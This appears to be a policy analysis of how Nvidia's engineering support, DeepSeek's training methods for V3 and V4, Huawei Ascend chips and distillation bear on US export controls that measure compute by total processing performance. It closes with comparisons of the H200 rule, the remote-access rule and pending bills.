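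### Nvidia's records and DeepSeek's words

According to Moolenaar, Nvidia's technology staff helped DeepSeek make major gains in training efficiency through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted an internal Nvidia document: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The H800 is a chip that Nvidia designed for China and sold there until American rules covered it in 2023, and a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Moolenaar concluded that Nvidia's support had let DeepSeek get nearly the best performance out of weakened chips, which the export controls were supposed to prevent.

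He did not say how much of the gain came from Nvidia or what DeepSeek would have managed alone, and he gave no dates. According to a Reuters report in The Standard of Hong Kong, the documents cover Nvidia's activities from 2024, the year DeepSeek trained and released V3. Help in the spring could have shaped the training run, while help in late December could only have made the finished model run faster. At least one record must be later, because it describes using DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, to write code for Nvidia's chips.

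Both phrases that Moolenaar quoted about efficiency appear word for word in DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The sentence about 2.788 million hours is in the abstract, and the introduction credits "our optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", where "our" means DeepSeek's. Nvidia's staff were probably quoting or summarising the report. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) attributed the co-design phrase to Nvidia, which makes it look like a description of joint work. The committee may well have read other records that do describe joint work, but these two quotations are evidence of what DeepSeek claimed for itself.

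Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist at the time and that Nvidia treated it as a commercial partner deserving "standard technical support". He did not accuse Nvidia of breaking a rule. He argued that Nvidia could not have known that the Chinese military would later use DeepSeek's models, and concluded that the Commerce Department should strictly enforce its conditions on H200 sales, even if that ended the sales.

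Nvidia responded to the military claim by telling Reuters that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. In the statement Reuters quoted, Nvidia neither confirmed nor disputed what Moolenaar had written about its engineers.

### 2,048 chips for 57 days

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The run took 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about 57 days on the full cluster. Pre-training, the main stage, took 54 of those days and used 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek's engineers pointed out that this figure leaves out all their earlier research and test runs, so it doesn't include the cost of learning how to do the final run.

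Meta needed about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train the largest model in its Llama 3.1 family, 11 times as many as DeepSeek needed for V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, explains most of the gap. Training V3 takes about 250 billion calculations per token, while the Llama model takes 2,448 billion, or 9.8 times as many. Meta also used about 5 per cent more text. Together these differences account for a factor of 10.3, leaving very little of the gap to other causes.

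The same figures give a rough estimate of how hard DeepSeek's chips worked during pre-training:

speed per chip = (14.8 trillion tokens × 250 billion calculations) ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 386 trillion calculations a second

That is 39 per cent of the H800's rating of about 990 trillion for 16-bit numbers. The same sum for Meta gives about 35 per cent. (DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's rating is twice as high, so by that measure it reached nearer 20 per cent.)

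DeepSeek's chips were about as busy as Meta's, and the saving came from a model that needs a tenth of the arithmetic. An application engineer mainly raises the speed of each chip and would have had much less to do with the model's design. But a model like V3 is unusually hard to run at normal speed, and DeepSeek needed a good deal of skilled work just to reach that speed.

### How the methods work

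V3 needs so little arithmetic because it is a "mixture of experts". It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts. For each token, the model scores all of these experts and uses the eight with the highest scores, plus one more expert that every token uses. Google's researchers had published such models years earlier, but DeepSeek's version has more and smaller experts than usual.

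If too many tokens go to the same experts, the chips that hold those experts are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers had usually added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead added a small adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones. The number affects only where tokens go, so it does little harm to what the model learns.

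DeepSeek also trained V3 largely on 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones and in theory let the chip calculate twice as fast. An 8-bit number can represent only a narrow range of sizes, so programs scale each block of numbers to make the largest one fit. If the largest is a million times larger than the rest, the rest become zero. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups of 128, so an extreme value could distort only the others in its group.

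The H800 also rounds off too much when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products. In one of DeepSeek's tests, this produced errors of nearly 2 per cent. To reduce these errors, the engineers moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on smaller models, the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

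Engineers from Nvidia, Arm and Intel had proposed 8-bit formats for AI in 2022, and Nvidia's software could already train with them. But DeepSeek reported that some existing frameworks, including one of Nvidia's, left the rounding problem in place by default. DeepSeek was therefore improving on its supplier's tools. A supplier's engineer could also save a customer weeks on this kind of problem, since Nvidia knows exactly how its chips round.

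The hardest problem was moving data. To comply with US rules, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between H800s in the same server from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. V3 spread its experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to move between chips constantly. DeepSeek found that sending them took about as long as the calculations, so doing one after the other would have left the chips idle about half the time.

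DeepSeek's answer was DualPipe, a method it built on a published one called ZeroBubble. A large model's layers are spread along a line of chips, and small batches of text normally enter at one end. In DualPipe they enter at both ends, so each chip always has two batches at different stages and can calculate on one while it sends data for the other. DeepSeek also restricted the model to choosing each token's experts from at most four servers. If a token needs three experts in one server, its data crosses the slow network once and then reaches all three over the faster internal links.

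The engineers wrote some of the communication code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. They also wrote the training program, HAI-LLM, from scratch.

Two other methods mostly make the finished model cheaper to run. While a model generates text, it has to store data about every earlier token, and V3 compresses this to 70 kilobytes a token, compared with 516 for the Llama model. V3 can also predict the token after next, as researchers at Meta had suggested. These predictions are right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so V3 generates text about 1.8 times as fast.

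These methods made up for slow links but not for a shortage of chips. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network could have connected up to 16,384 chips, and that DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

### How much Nvidia could have added

DeepSeek's papers suggest that its own staff did most of this work, but DeepSeek has an interest in giving that impression, and a technical paper is unlikely to mention informal help from a supplier. Stronger evidence is that DeepSeek had already used the mixture of experts and the compressed memory in its previous model, V2, and had tried 8-bit training on smaller models before a full run. So an outsider who joined late could have improved these methods but not invented them.

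If Nvidia's engineers were responsible for a quarter of the run's speed, then without them it would have taken 76 days instead of 57 and cost about $1.9 million more. If Nvidia supplied the whole solution to the communication problem, and DeepSeek would never have found it alone, the run might have taken twice as long without its help, delaying V3's release by about two months. Either delay could matter in a fast-moving field, but neither is large enough to justify Moolenaar's claim that the support "enabled" DeepSeek to reach the frontier.

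This reasoning covers only help that makes a run faster. A training run can also fail altogether, and an engineer who finds the fault in time contributes much more than a quarter of the speed. Moolenaar did not describe help of that kind, but DeepSeek did have a run fail the following year, on another company's chips.

### Huawei's engineers and the failed run

DeepSeek's work with Huawei began well. According to Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), Huawei's leaders decided on 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, that the company's cloud service should support DeepSeek's models quickly. The two companies worked over the Lunar New Year holiday to prepare Huawei's Ascend chips for inference, which means running a finished model.

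Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Even with a team of Huawei engineers on site, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The Financial Times based its report on three unnamed people, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

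DeepSeek's staff had trained V3 only months before, and Huawei's engineers were in the building, so they had about as much skill and support as any customer could want. The problem was probably the product. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Western analysts blamed unstable chips and slow connections between them, and that Ritwik Gupta of the University of California, Berkeley, considered Huawei's software worse than Nvidia's. The hardware was weaker too. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's B200 can read its memory almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C can.

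Instability is a more likely reason than slow links, because it gets worse as a cluster grows. Slow links alone can't be the reason, since DeepSeek had just trained a model on chips with deliberately slowed links. If each chip fails once in three years, a cluster of 2,048 chips has a failure about every 13 hours, and engineers can restart training from a saved copy. If each chip fails once in three months, the cluster has a failure about once an hour, and training may never make progress. A visiting engineer can diagnose this problem but can't fix it without better chips or system software.

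The failure also illustrates how a supplier's engineers gain skill by working with customers. Nvidia's engineers have helped many customers train very large models, so they know which faults to expect. In early 2025 Huawei had few such customers, and its engineers were probably meeting some of DeepSeek's problems for the first time. They will have learned a lot, which should benefit Huawei's next demanding customer.

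One failed run is weak evidence about vendor support in general, but it suggests that support helps most when the chips already work and the customer is not using them well. A newcomer to Nvidia's chips fits that description better than DeepSeek does with either company's chips.

### What DeepSeek's 2026 models run on

In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Hours later Huawei announced that its Ascend machines fully supported both and that part of V4-Flash's training had run on its chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. In February a senior American official had told reporters that DeepSeek trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced, which US rules keep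 out of China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) gives the location as a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

| Model | Chips used for training | Chips used to run it |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | Nvidia H800s |
| R1 (January 2025) | Nvidia | Nvidia, and soon Huawei Ascend |
| R2 (2025) | Ascend tried without success, then Nvidia | Ascend, by press reports |
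| V4-Pro (April 2026) | Not stated by DeepSeek | Nvidia and Ascend |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | Partly Ascend, according to Huawei | Nvidia, Ascend and others |
| V5 (planned) | Ascend 950, by press reports | |

Both claims about V4 could be true, because training has several stages and there were two models. Huawei wanted the credit, and the American official was arguing for stricter enforcement without publishing any evidence. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contains some indirect clues. The company's engineers built V4's training program on V3's and checked new code against versions written in CUDA. The most likely reading is that Nvidia chips did most of the pre-training and Ascend chips did some lighter work.

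Others have since used Ascend for that lighter work. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Huawei's chips had handled post-training, the stage that refines a model after pre-training, while Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole. The July paper *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of the V4 models on a large Ascend machine. Post-training took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours, so it is a much easier test than the one DeepSeek failed in 2025.

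Developers often show chipmakers a new model before release so that the chipmakers' engineers can tune their software for it. DeepSeek did not show V4 to Nvidia or AMD, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. By then DeepSeek also seems to have decided that it could do without Nvidia's help. Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek withheld the model, though, and politics may have mattered more than confidence.

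### Papers, code and people

Someone who wants to train a model as DeepSeek did can now learn most of the methods without speaking to Nvidia or DeepSeek. The V3 paper describes them in detail, and in early 2025 DeepSeek published much of the code, including DeepGEMM, which does the 8-bit arithmetic, and DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts. For a customer with H800s and a similar model, these libraries may be more useful than a visit from an application engineer, because they are free and reflect months of tuning.

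DeepSeek has done the same for Huawei's chips. On 1 December 2026 it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend for paying customers (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, presented the release as sharing hard-won experience with other Chinese teams, which had been adapting their software to Ascend slowly and alone. The newspaper has a patriotic reason to promote the release, but its point about duplicated effort is sensible. Huawei's own engineers could have taught each customer in turn, but now all of them can download the same code.

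Published code still takes work to use, especially on a different chip. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes moving that model to four older AMD accelerators. The first task was to make the model give correct answers again. The finished system generated about 89 tokens a second for one user and 1,327 a second for 64 users at once. The job did not depend on a supplier's engineer, though one might have shortened it.

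People carry more know-how than code does, because they also know what failed and why. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. At least one DeepSeek researcher had been an intern at Nvidia, according to a scientist on his former team there. Luo Fuli, a co-author of DeepSeek's V3 paper, later left to work on models at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi.

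An employee who moves stays for years and can answer more questions than an application engineer on a short visit. But the Hoover figures fit better with DeepSeek having built most of its skill by practising on its own cluster than with it having depended on people trained abroad.

### Distillation

American officials and companies have paid more attention to distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* (2026) describes a White House memo and a diplomatic cable on the subject, as well as accusations made in February 2026 by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude.

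Distillation passes on different things from vendor support. A model that imitates Claude's answers may reason better, but its developers learn nothing about how to keep 2,000 chips busy. Distillation can't explain the 2.788 million hours either, because 96 per cent of them went on pre-training and distilled answers mostly matter in post-training. If each of the 150,000 exchanges held 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million, about 0.001 per cent of the 32 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash.

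A small amount of the right data can still improve a model a lot in post-training, because it trains the model to use what it has already learned. DeepSeek does this with its own models. It improved V3 by training it on the output of an early R1, and it built V4 by training separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other subjects and then distilling them into one model. If the main worry is how capable Chinese models are, distillation may matter more than anything a vendor's application engineer does, since the student model benefits from some of the research and compute that went into the teacher. Distillation also works whatever chips the student's developer has bought.

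These routes all depend partly on one another. A team needs skill to use published code, and a distilled model still has to start from a good pre-trained one. That makes it hard to attribute any particular success to vendor support alone. It also means that a government that stopped only vendor support would leave a company like DeepSeek with most of what it needs.

### Whether the skill carries over to other chips

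If DeepSeek learned anything from Nvidia's engineers, the value of that knowledge now depends on how much of it applies to Huawei's chips. The PTX code is useless on those chips, and so is the knowledge that 20 of an H800's 132 processing units should move data. The ideas behind both have transferred much better.

The clearest example is DeepSeek V4's new method for keeping chips calculating while they exchange data, which V3 did with older methods. DeepSeek's engineers divided the model's experts into small groups, called waves, so that a chip calculates on one wave while it receives the data for the next and sends back the results of the last. They tested this on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and reported that models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with a good conventional program. They gave a single range for both kinds of chip, so the gain on Ascend could be at the lower end.

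They also worked out how fast a chip's links need to be for this to work. Let h be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and d the inner width of an expert. Processing one token in one expert takes 6 × h × d calculations, while sending the token there and back takes 3 × h bytes. Communication stays hidden as long as

calculations per second ÷ bytes per second ≤ (6 × h × d) ÷ (3 × h) = 2 × d

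In V4-Pro, d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 calculations per byte. A chip that actually performs 1,000 trillion calculations a second therefore needs links of about 163 gigabytes a second, and faster links would add little. This know-how is portable because nothing in it is specific to Nvidia. DeepSeek published it as advice to chipmakers, but a buyer of chips with slow links can also use it to design a model that suits those chips.

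DeepSeek then released Ascend versions of DeepGEMM, DeepEP and several other libraries on 30 September 2026, about 19 months after the CUDA originals. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, described the release as a trade, in which Huawei has chips but no leading AI developer of its own to show how well they work, while DeepSeek has the models and engineers but can't buy the compute it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, possibly by 2027. If Nvidia's engineers did teach DeepSeek something general in 2024, some of it has probably reached Huawei's other customers through this code.

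Moving a finished model between chips is already fairly quick. On the day of DeepSeek's V4 preview, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced that its software could run V4-Flash on more than eight kinds of chip, including those of Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads (eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026)). Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies told Reuters that AI coding tools were cutting the time needed to make software run well on new hardware "from months to weeks". That makes switching chips easier, but it also makes a supplier's engineers less valuable, because tuning software is much of what they do for customers.

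Training a model on Ascend chips is harder than running one on them, and DeepSeek failed at it in 2025. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, described the plan as a move from inference to full training. Since the first attempt, DeepSeek has rewritten its main libraries for the newer Ascend 950, and Huawei's engineers have worked with a demanding customer for two years. A success would show that a company that learned to train models on Nvidia's chips can also train them on another maker's, but not whether that skill, Huawei's support or the better chip contributed most.

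## How controls on computing power should count know-how

US export rules for AI chips measure the hardware, but what a buyer gets out of the hardware varies widely. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the calculations per token that Meta needed for its largest Llama 3.1 model. A government that limits chips in order to limit AI training needs a measure that includes the buyer's skill. Effective compute is such a measure, and one way to write it is

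effective compute = chips × speed × time × utilisation × training efficiency

"Chips" is the number of chips the buyer can use, "speed" is how many calculations each chip is rated to perform per second, and "time" is how long the buyer has them. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips reach on the buyer's own programs, after subtracting hours lost to faults. Training efficiency is how much each calculation contributes to the finished model, compared with a standard method that scores 1. A method that trains an equally good model with half the calculations scores 2.

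TPP covers the first two terms. The last two, utilisation and training efficiency, depend on skill, and a supplier's support can raise both. An application engineer can raise utilisation by keeping the chips from waiting for data, and training efficiency by showing the customer how to train on 8-bit numbers. TPP doesn't count the gain from 8-bit training because it multiplies speed by bit length.

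Utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, so a buyer that starts at 30 per cent can at best slightly more than triple its output. Training efficiency has no such limit, but it depends mostly on model design, which customers usually do themselves. Outside support therefore tends to raise utilisation, which has less room to grow.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals

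12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips

or 95 servers. Suppose that a customer's 760 chips run at 30 per cent of their rated speed and that the supplier's engineers raise this to 45 per cent. Both percentages are illustrative. The chips would then do as much work as

760 × 45 ÷ 30 = 1,140 chips

at the old rate. The extra 380 chips' worth of work would equal 6 million TPP, half the threshold, and would appear on no licence application.

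Pre-training V3 took about 3.7 trillion trillion calculations. At 30 per cent utilisation, 760 H200s would need about 190 days to do them, and at 45 per cent about 126 days. So a company held to the threshold could still train a model like V3, and the support would let it finish about two months sooner.

A skilled customer would gain less from help. DeepSeek's chips reached roughly 39 per cent of their rated 16-bit performance during V3's pre-training, before counting any help. If engineers had raised that to 42 per cent, 760 chips would have done the work of about 820.

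The gain can also spread beyond the chips in the order. Suppose the customer also owns 20,000 Chinese chips, each half as fast as an H200, and half of the improvement carries over to them, taking them from 30 to 37.5 per cent. That adds as much work as 2,500 more H200s would do at the old rate, over three times the number the supplier delivered. The customer can also apply the same skill to the chips that replace these. If none of the skill carries over, because it consists of tricks for one supplier's software, there is no extra gain.

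It seems more practical to keep TPP as a measure of hardware, and put any limits on support in the licence terms, than to adjust the threshold for know-how. To allow no more than 760 untuned chips' worth of work, a government would set the limit for customers with full support at 8 million TPP, or about 500 H200s. Officials would then need to know each customer's utilisation, which changes with every program and which the customer could easily understate. The adjustment would also miss the gain from support on the customer's other chips.

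### The H200 rule

The rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China took effect on 15 January 2026, when it appeared in the Federal Register (2026). Until then, BIS had reviewed licence applications for such sales with a presumption of denial. It now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, as long as they were already on sale in the United States.

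The applicant must make nine certifications, several of which concern computing power. The combined total processing performance (TPP) of a chip model's shipments to China and Macau can't exceed 50 per cent of the TPP of that model's shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' speed, memory and links.

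Other certifications cover the customer. The applicant has to confirm that the chips are not for military use, explain how the buyer will screen its own customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers the model learned) to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. The rule therefore also covers what customers make with the chips. None of the nine certifications mentions application engineers, training courses or tuning.

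BIS wrote the conditions partly to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities don't exceed America's, but a cap on TPP can't guarantee that. If shipments to China reached the 50 per cent cap, and Chinese users ran their H200s at 45 per cent of rated performance while American users ran theirs at 30, Chinese users would get 75 per cent as much work from that model as American users. If the rates were reversed, they would get 33 per cent.

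So far the cap has hardly mattered. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### Guidance on help with AI training

BIS came closest to controlling support in May 2025, when it issued guidance on AI training. It warned US persons that they may need a licence to help train a model for a company based in China or another embargoed country, if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This counts know-how directly, because the help can require a licence even if no chip changes hands. But the guidance only interpreted existing restrictions, and it leaves out help for ordinary commercial customers. It would probably not have applied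 to Nvidia's work with DeepSeek, since even Moolenaar argued that Nvidia could not have known how the Chinese military would use DeepSeek's models.

In 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for advanced chips going to Chinese-owned companies outside China. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the department did not require data centres to stop using the chips they had, or suppliers to stop servicing the servers. Under the department's October 2022 rules, American engineers had to leave advanced Chinese chip factories. Suppliers' software updates make AI servers faster, so continued support may have been worth something to these data centres, though probably less than the chips they already had.

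### The remote-access rule

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That reasoning fit a system designed to control goods, software and technology, because the renter received none of these.

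The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications case by case. A data centre that already serves such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media, because BIS thinks they don't pose the same threat.

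Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers the software and technology associated with the chips, but only total processing performance (TPP) counts towards the threshold. Two data centres that each rent out 700 H200s therefore count the same towards the threshold, even if one provides only a login and the other lends the customer a team of engineers for six months.

The threshold also doesn't account for how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that rented 700 H200s for two years would stay below it and get about 12.3 million chip-hours, more than four times what V3's final run used. A company that rented 1,400 for two months would get 2 million chip-hours, less than V3 needed, but the data centre would need a licence. Adding up the chip-hours each customer uses would fix this, and data centres already keep such records for billing.

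Chips count together if they are in "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network as a unified whole. This makes sense for training, where thousands of chips must exchange results constantly. Links matter less for running finished models, which a company can spread over several unconnected sites. Under the wording Morrison Foerster describes, a company could apparently rent just under 760 H200s at each of five unlinked sites without any site crossing the threshold.

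### Three bills on the way into law

Congress is close to adding three more controls by attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that the bills were set to be added to the Senate's version. Tim Scott endorsed them for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. None of the three was law as of 5 December, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

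The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of exported AI chips by location or inventory. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

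| Rule or bill | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it counts in compute | What it counts in know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 guidance | Interprets existing restrictions | Chips for training military or weapons models | Help with training such models |
| H200 rule | In force since 15 January 2026 | Speed and memory of each chip, and total TPP | Nothing |
| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026, open to comment until 19 January 2027 | TPP that a data centre provides | Technology associated with the chips, but not in the threshold |
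| AI Overwatch Act | Agreed for the defence bill | Class of chip, and remote access | Nothing in its reported terms |
| Chip Security Act | Agreed for the defence bill | Where the chips are | Nothing in its reported terms |
| MATCH Act | Agreed for the defence bill | Machines that make chips | Servicing of those machines |

The MATCH Act has the broadest limits on support, but they apply to chip factories. For AI chips, American law counts know-how mainly when the customer has a military or weapons purpose.

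### Why the Netherlands objects

As introduced on 2 April 2026, the MATCH Act would have ended servicing of restricted machines already in China, barring ASML from sending technicians, spare parts or software updates. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reported in October that the Dutch government wanted the bill dropped.

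The financial loss is one reason. ASML is thought to earn $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from servicing in China, and it could lose up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales. More than 300 of its DUV machines are probably running there, so each brings in roughly $3 million to $5 million a year in service income. ASML could also break Chinese law by obeying American law, because under decrees that China adopted in 2026, a foreign firm risks heavy penalties if it drops a contract because of another country's sanctions. Some Dutch critics resent these losses and risks while Washington exempts American companies. They point to Nvidia, which the US government let sell chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

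Critics of the bill also think a freeze could backfire, because Chinese chipmakers might take apart, modify and copy the scanners they own. This is a weaker objection than the cost. The risk is plausible, since a factory may well dismantle a broken scanner that nobody will repair. But Chinese engineers already take ASML parts apart, and they are held back mostly by optics and experience. A few dozen broken scanners would help little with either.

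Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, the Netherlands is protecting sales that it will lose anyway. But it might not lose them for another ten years, and ASML could spend the revenue from those years on staying ahead.

In negotiation, lawmakers replaced the servicing ban with a requirement for US permission, so the effect depends on how American officials use it. They could refuse every request, which would amount to the original ban, or let ASML's technicians make repairs but not train the factory's staff. The second policy would treat servicing as a possible transfer of skill. It would disappoint those who want a ban because the machines might fail without ASML, since it would keep them running. It would suit those who want China to stay dependent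 on ASML, because a factory has little reason to learn hard repairs if its supplier always does them. Chinese factories kept their etchers working after the American engineers left in 2022, but lithography machines are more complex and Chinese toolmakers are further from replacing them.

### Four ways to supply a customer

A government that can attach conditions to a sale can allow it with full support or with only the support needed to keep the chips running. It can also let the customer rent chips in a data centre elsewhere, or refuse everything.

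To compare the four, suppose that a customer wants 760 H200s for four years and owns no other AI chips. With full support, it runs them at 45 per cent utilisation from the start. With minimum support, it starts at 30 per cent and reaches 35, 40 and then 45 per cent on its own. If it rents, the data centre's staff help it reach 45 per cent at once. One chip-year is one chip running at its full rated speed for a year. All the utilisation figures are again illustrative.

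| Design | Chip-years over four years | Chip-years if the seller cuts off the customer after two |
|---|---|---|
| Sale with full support | 1,368 | 1,368, minus whatever breaks |
| Sale with minimum support | 1,140 | 1,140, minus whatever breaks |
| Rented compute | 1,368 | 684 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Withholding the extra support reduces the customer's effective compute by only a sixth. If the customer never learned to do better than 30 per cent, it would get 912 chip-years, a third less than with full support. So for a customer with no other chips, the decision to sell it chips matters much more than the decision to provide extra support.

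The result changes if the customer also owns the 20,000 slower Chinese chips and half of the improvement carries over to them. On those chips, it would be 7.5 percentage points ahead of where learning alone would have put it in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, with no lead by the fourth. The chips are equivalent to 10,000 H200s, so the support would add 1,500 chip-years, more than the whole order supplied. Support matters more relative to the chips when a customer has a larger supply from elsewhere, and Chinese companies' supply from elsewhere is growing quickly. But the companies with the most chips tend to have the best engineers, so the 1,500 is probably too high for Alibaba or DeepSeek.

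Minimum support is hardest to define, because the existing licence exception leaves it unclear whether a supplier's engineer may work on the customer's own training program. A government could require a licence for that work only on clusters above a threshold, such as the 12 million TPP in the remote-access rule. That would affect a few dozen customers, but not universities or small companies.

Customers who rent chips learn nearly as much about building models as those who buy them, but less about the machines. Their programmers write for the same chips and learn to fix the same bottlenecks. They don't learn to cable, cool or repair a cluster, because the data centre's staff do that, and they never have a chip to take apart. The provider can cut them off in a day, though they keep any models they have trained and copied out. Since many supporters of controls worry mainly about models, renting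 is safer than selling mostly because it limits how long the customer can use the chips.

A customer refused hardware gets whatever it can elsewhere. If it buys Huawei's chips, it learns to use them and Huawei learns from its complaints. Because of this learning, which the table does not show, refusal has the clearest effect in the first few years, before the domestic supplier has grown.

### What each view would choose

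Someone who thinks a sale moves only the hardware would see little difference between full and minimum support. They would keep counting TPP and be fairly satisfied with the remote-access rule, although they might add time to its threshold. They would decide whether to sell by asking how dangerous 760 more chips would be in a particular customer's hands.

People who think support carries know-how would rule out full support first. They could accept a sale with minimum support, or rented compute if the provider's staff limited their advice to faults and outages. They would object mainly that current law restricts help with training only for military intelligence and weapons, although skill learned on a commercial model applies equally to a military one. They would probably like the MATCH Act's permission system if officials used it to refuse training.

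Those who believe that sales keep a buyer dependent would choose full support, because an engineer who tunes a customer's code for CUDA makes it harder for that customer to leave. Renting out compute serves their aim almost as well. In their view, the remote-access rule works against that aim by pushing Chinese developers who still write for CUDA in Malaysia or Singapore toward other chips. They would see an 18-month ban on Blackwell as worse still, because customers would have time to switch to Huawei and no reason to return when it ended. But Beijing also restricts purchases of Nvidia's chips, so Washington may no longer be able to choose this policy by itself.

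The second and third groups agree that support changes the customer, but they want opposite policies. Much of their disagreement is about whether the customer learns general skills or habits tied to one product. A rule could in principle let a supplier advise on its own libraries without a licence but require one to teach methods that work on any chip, though the same engineer often does both in an afternoon.

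### Could officials enforce limits on support?

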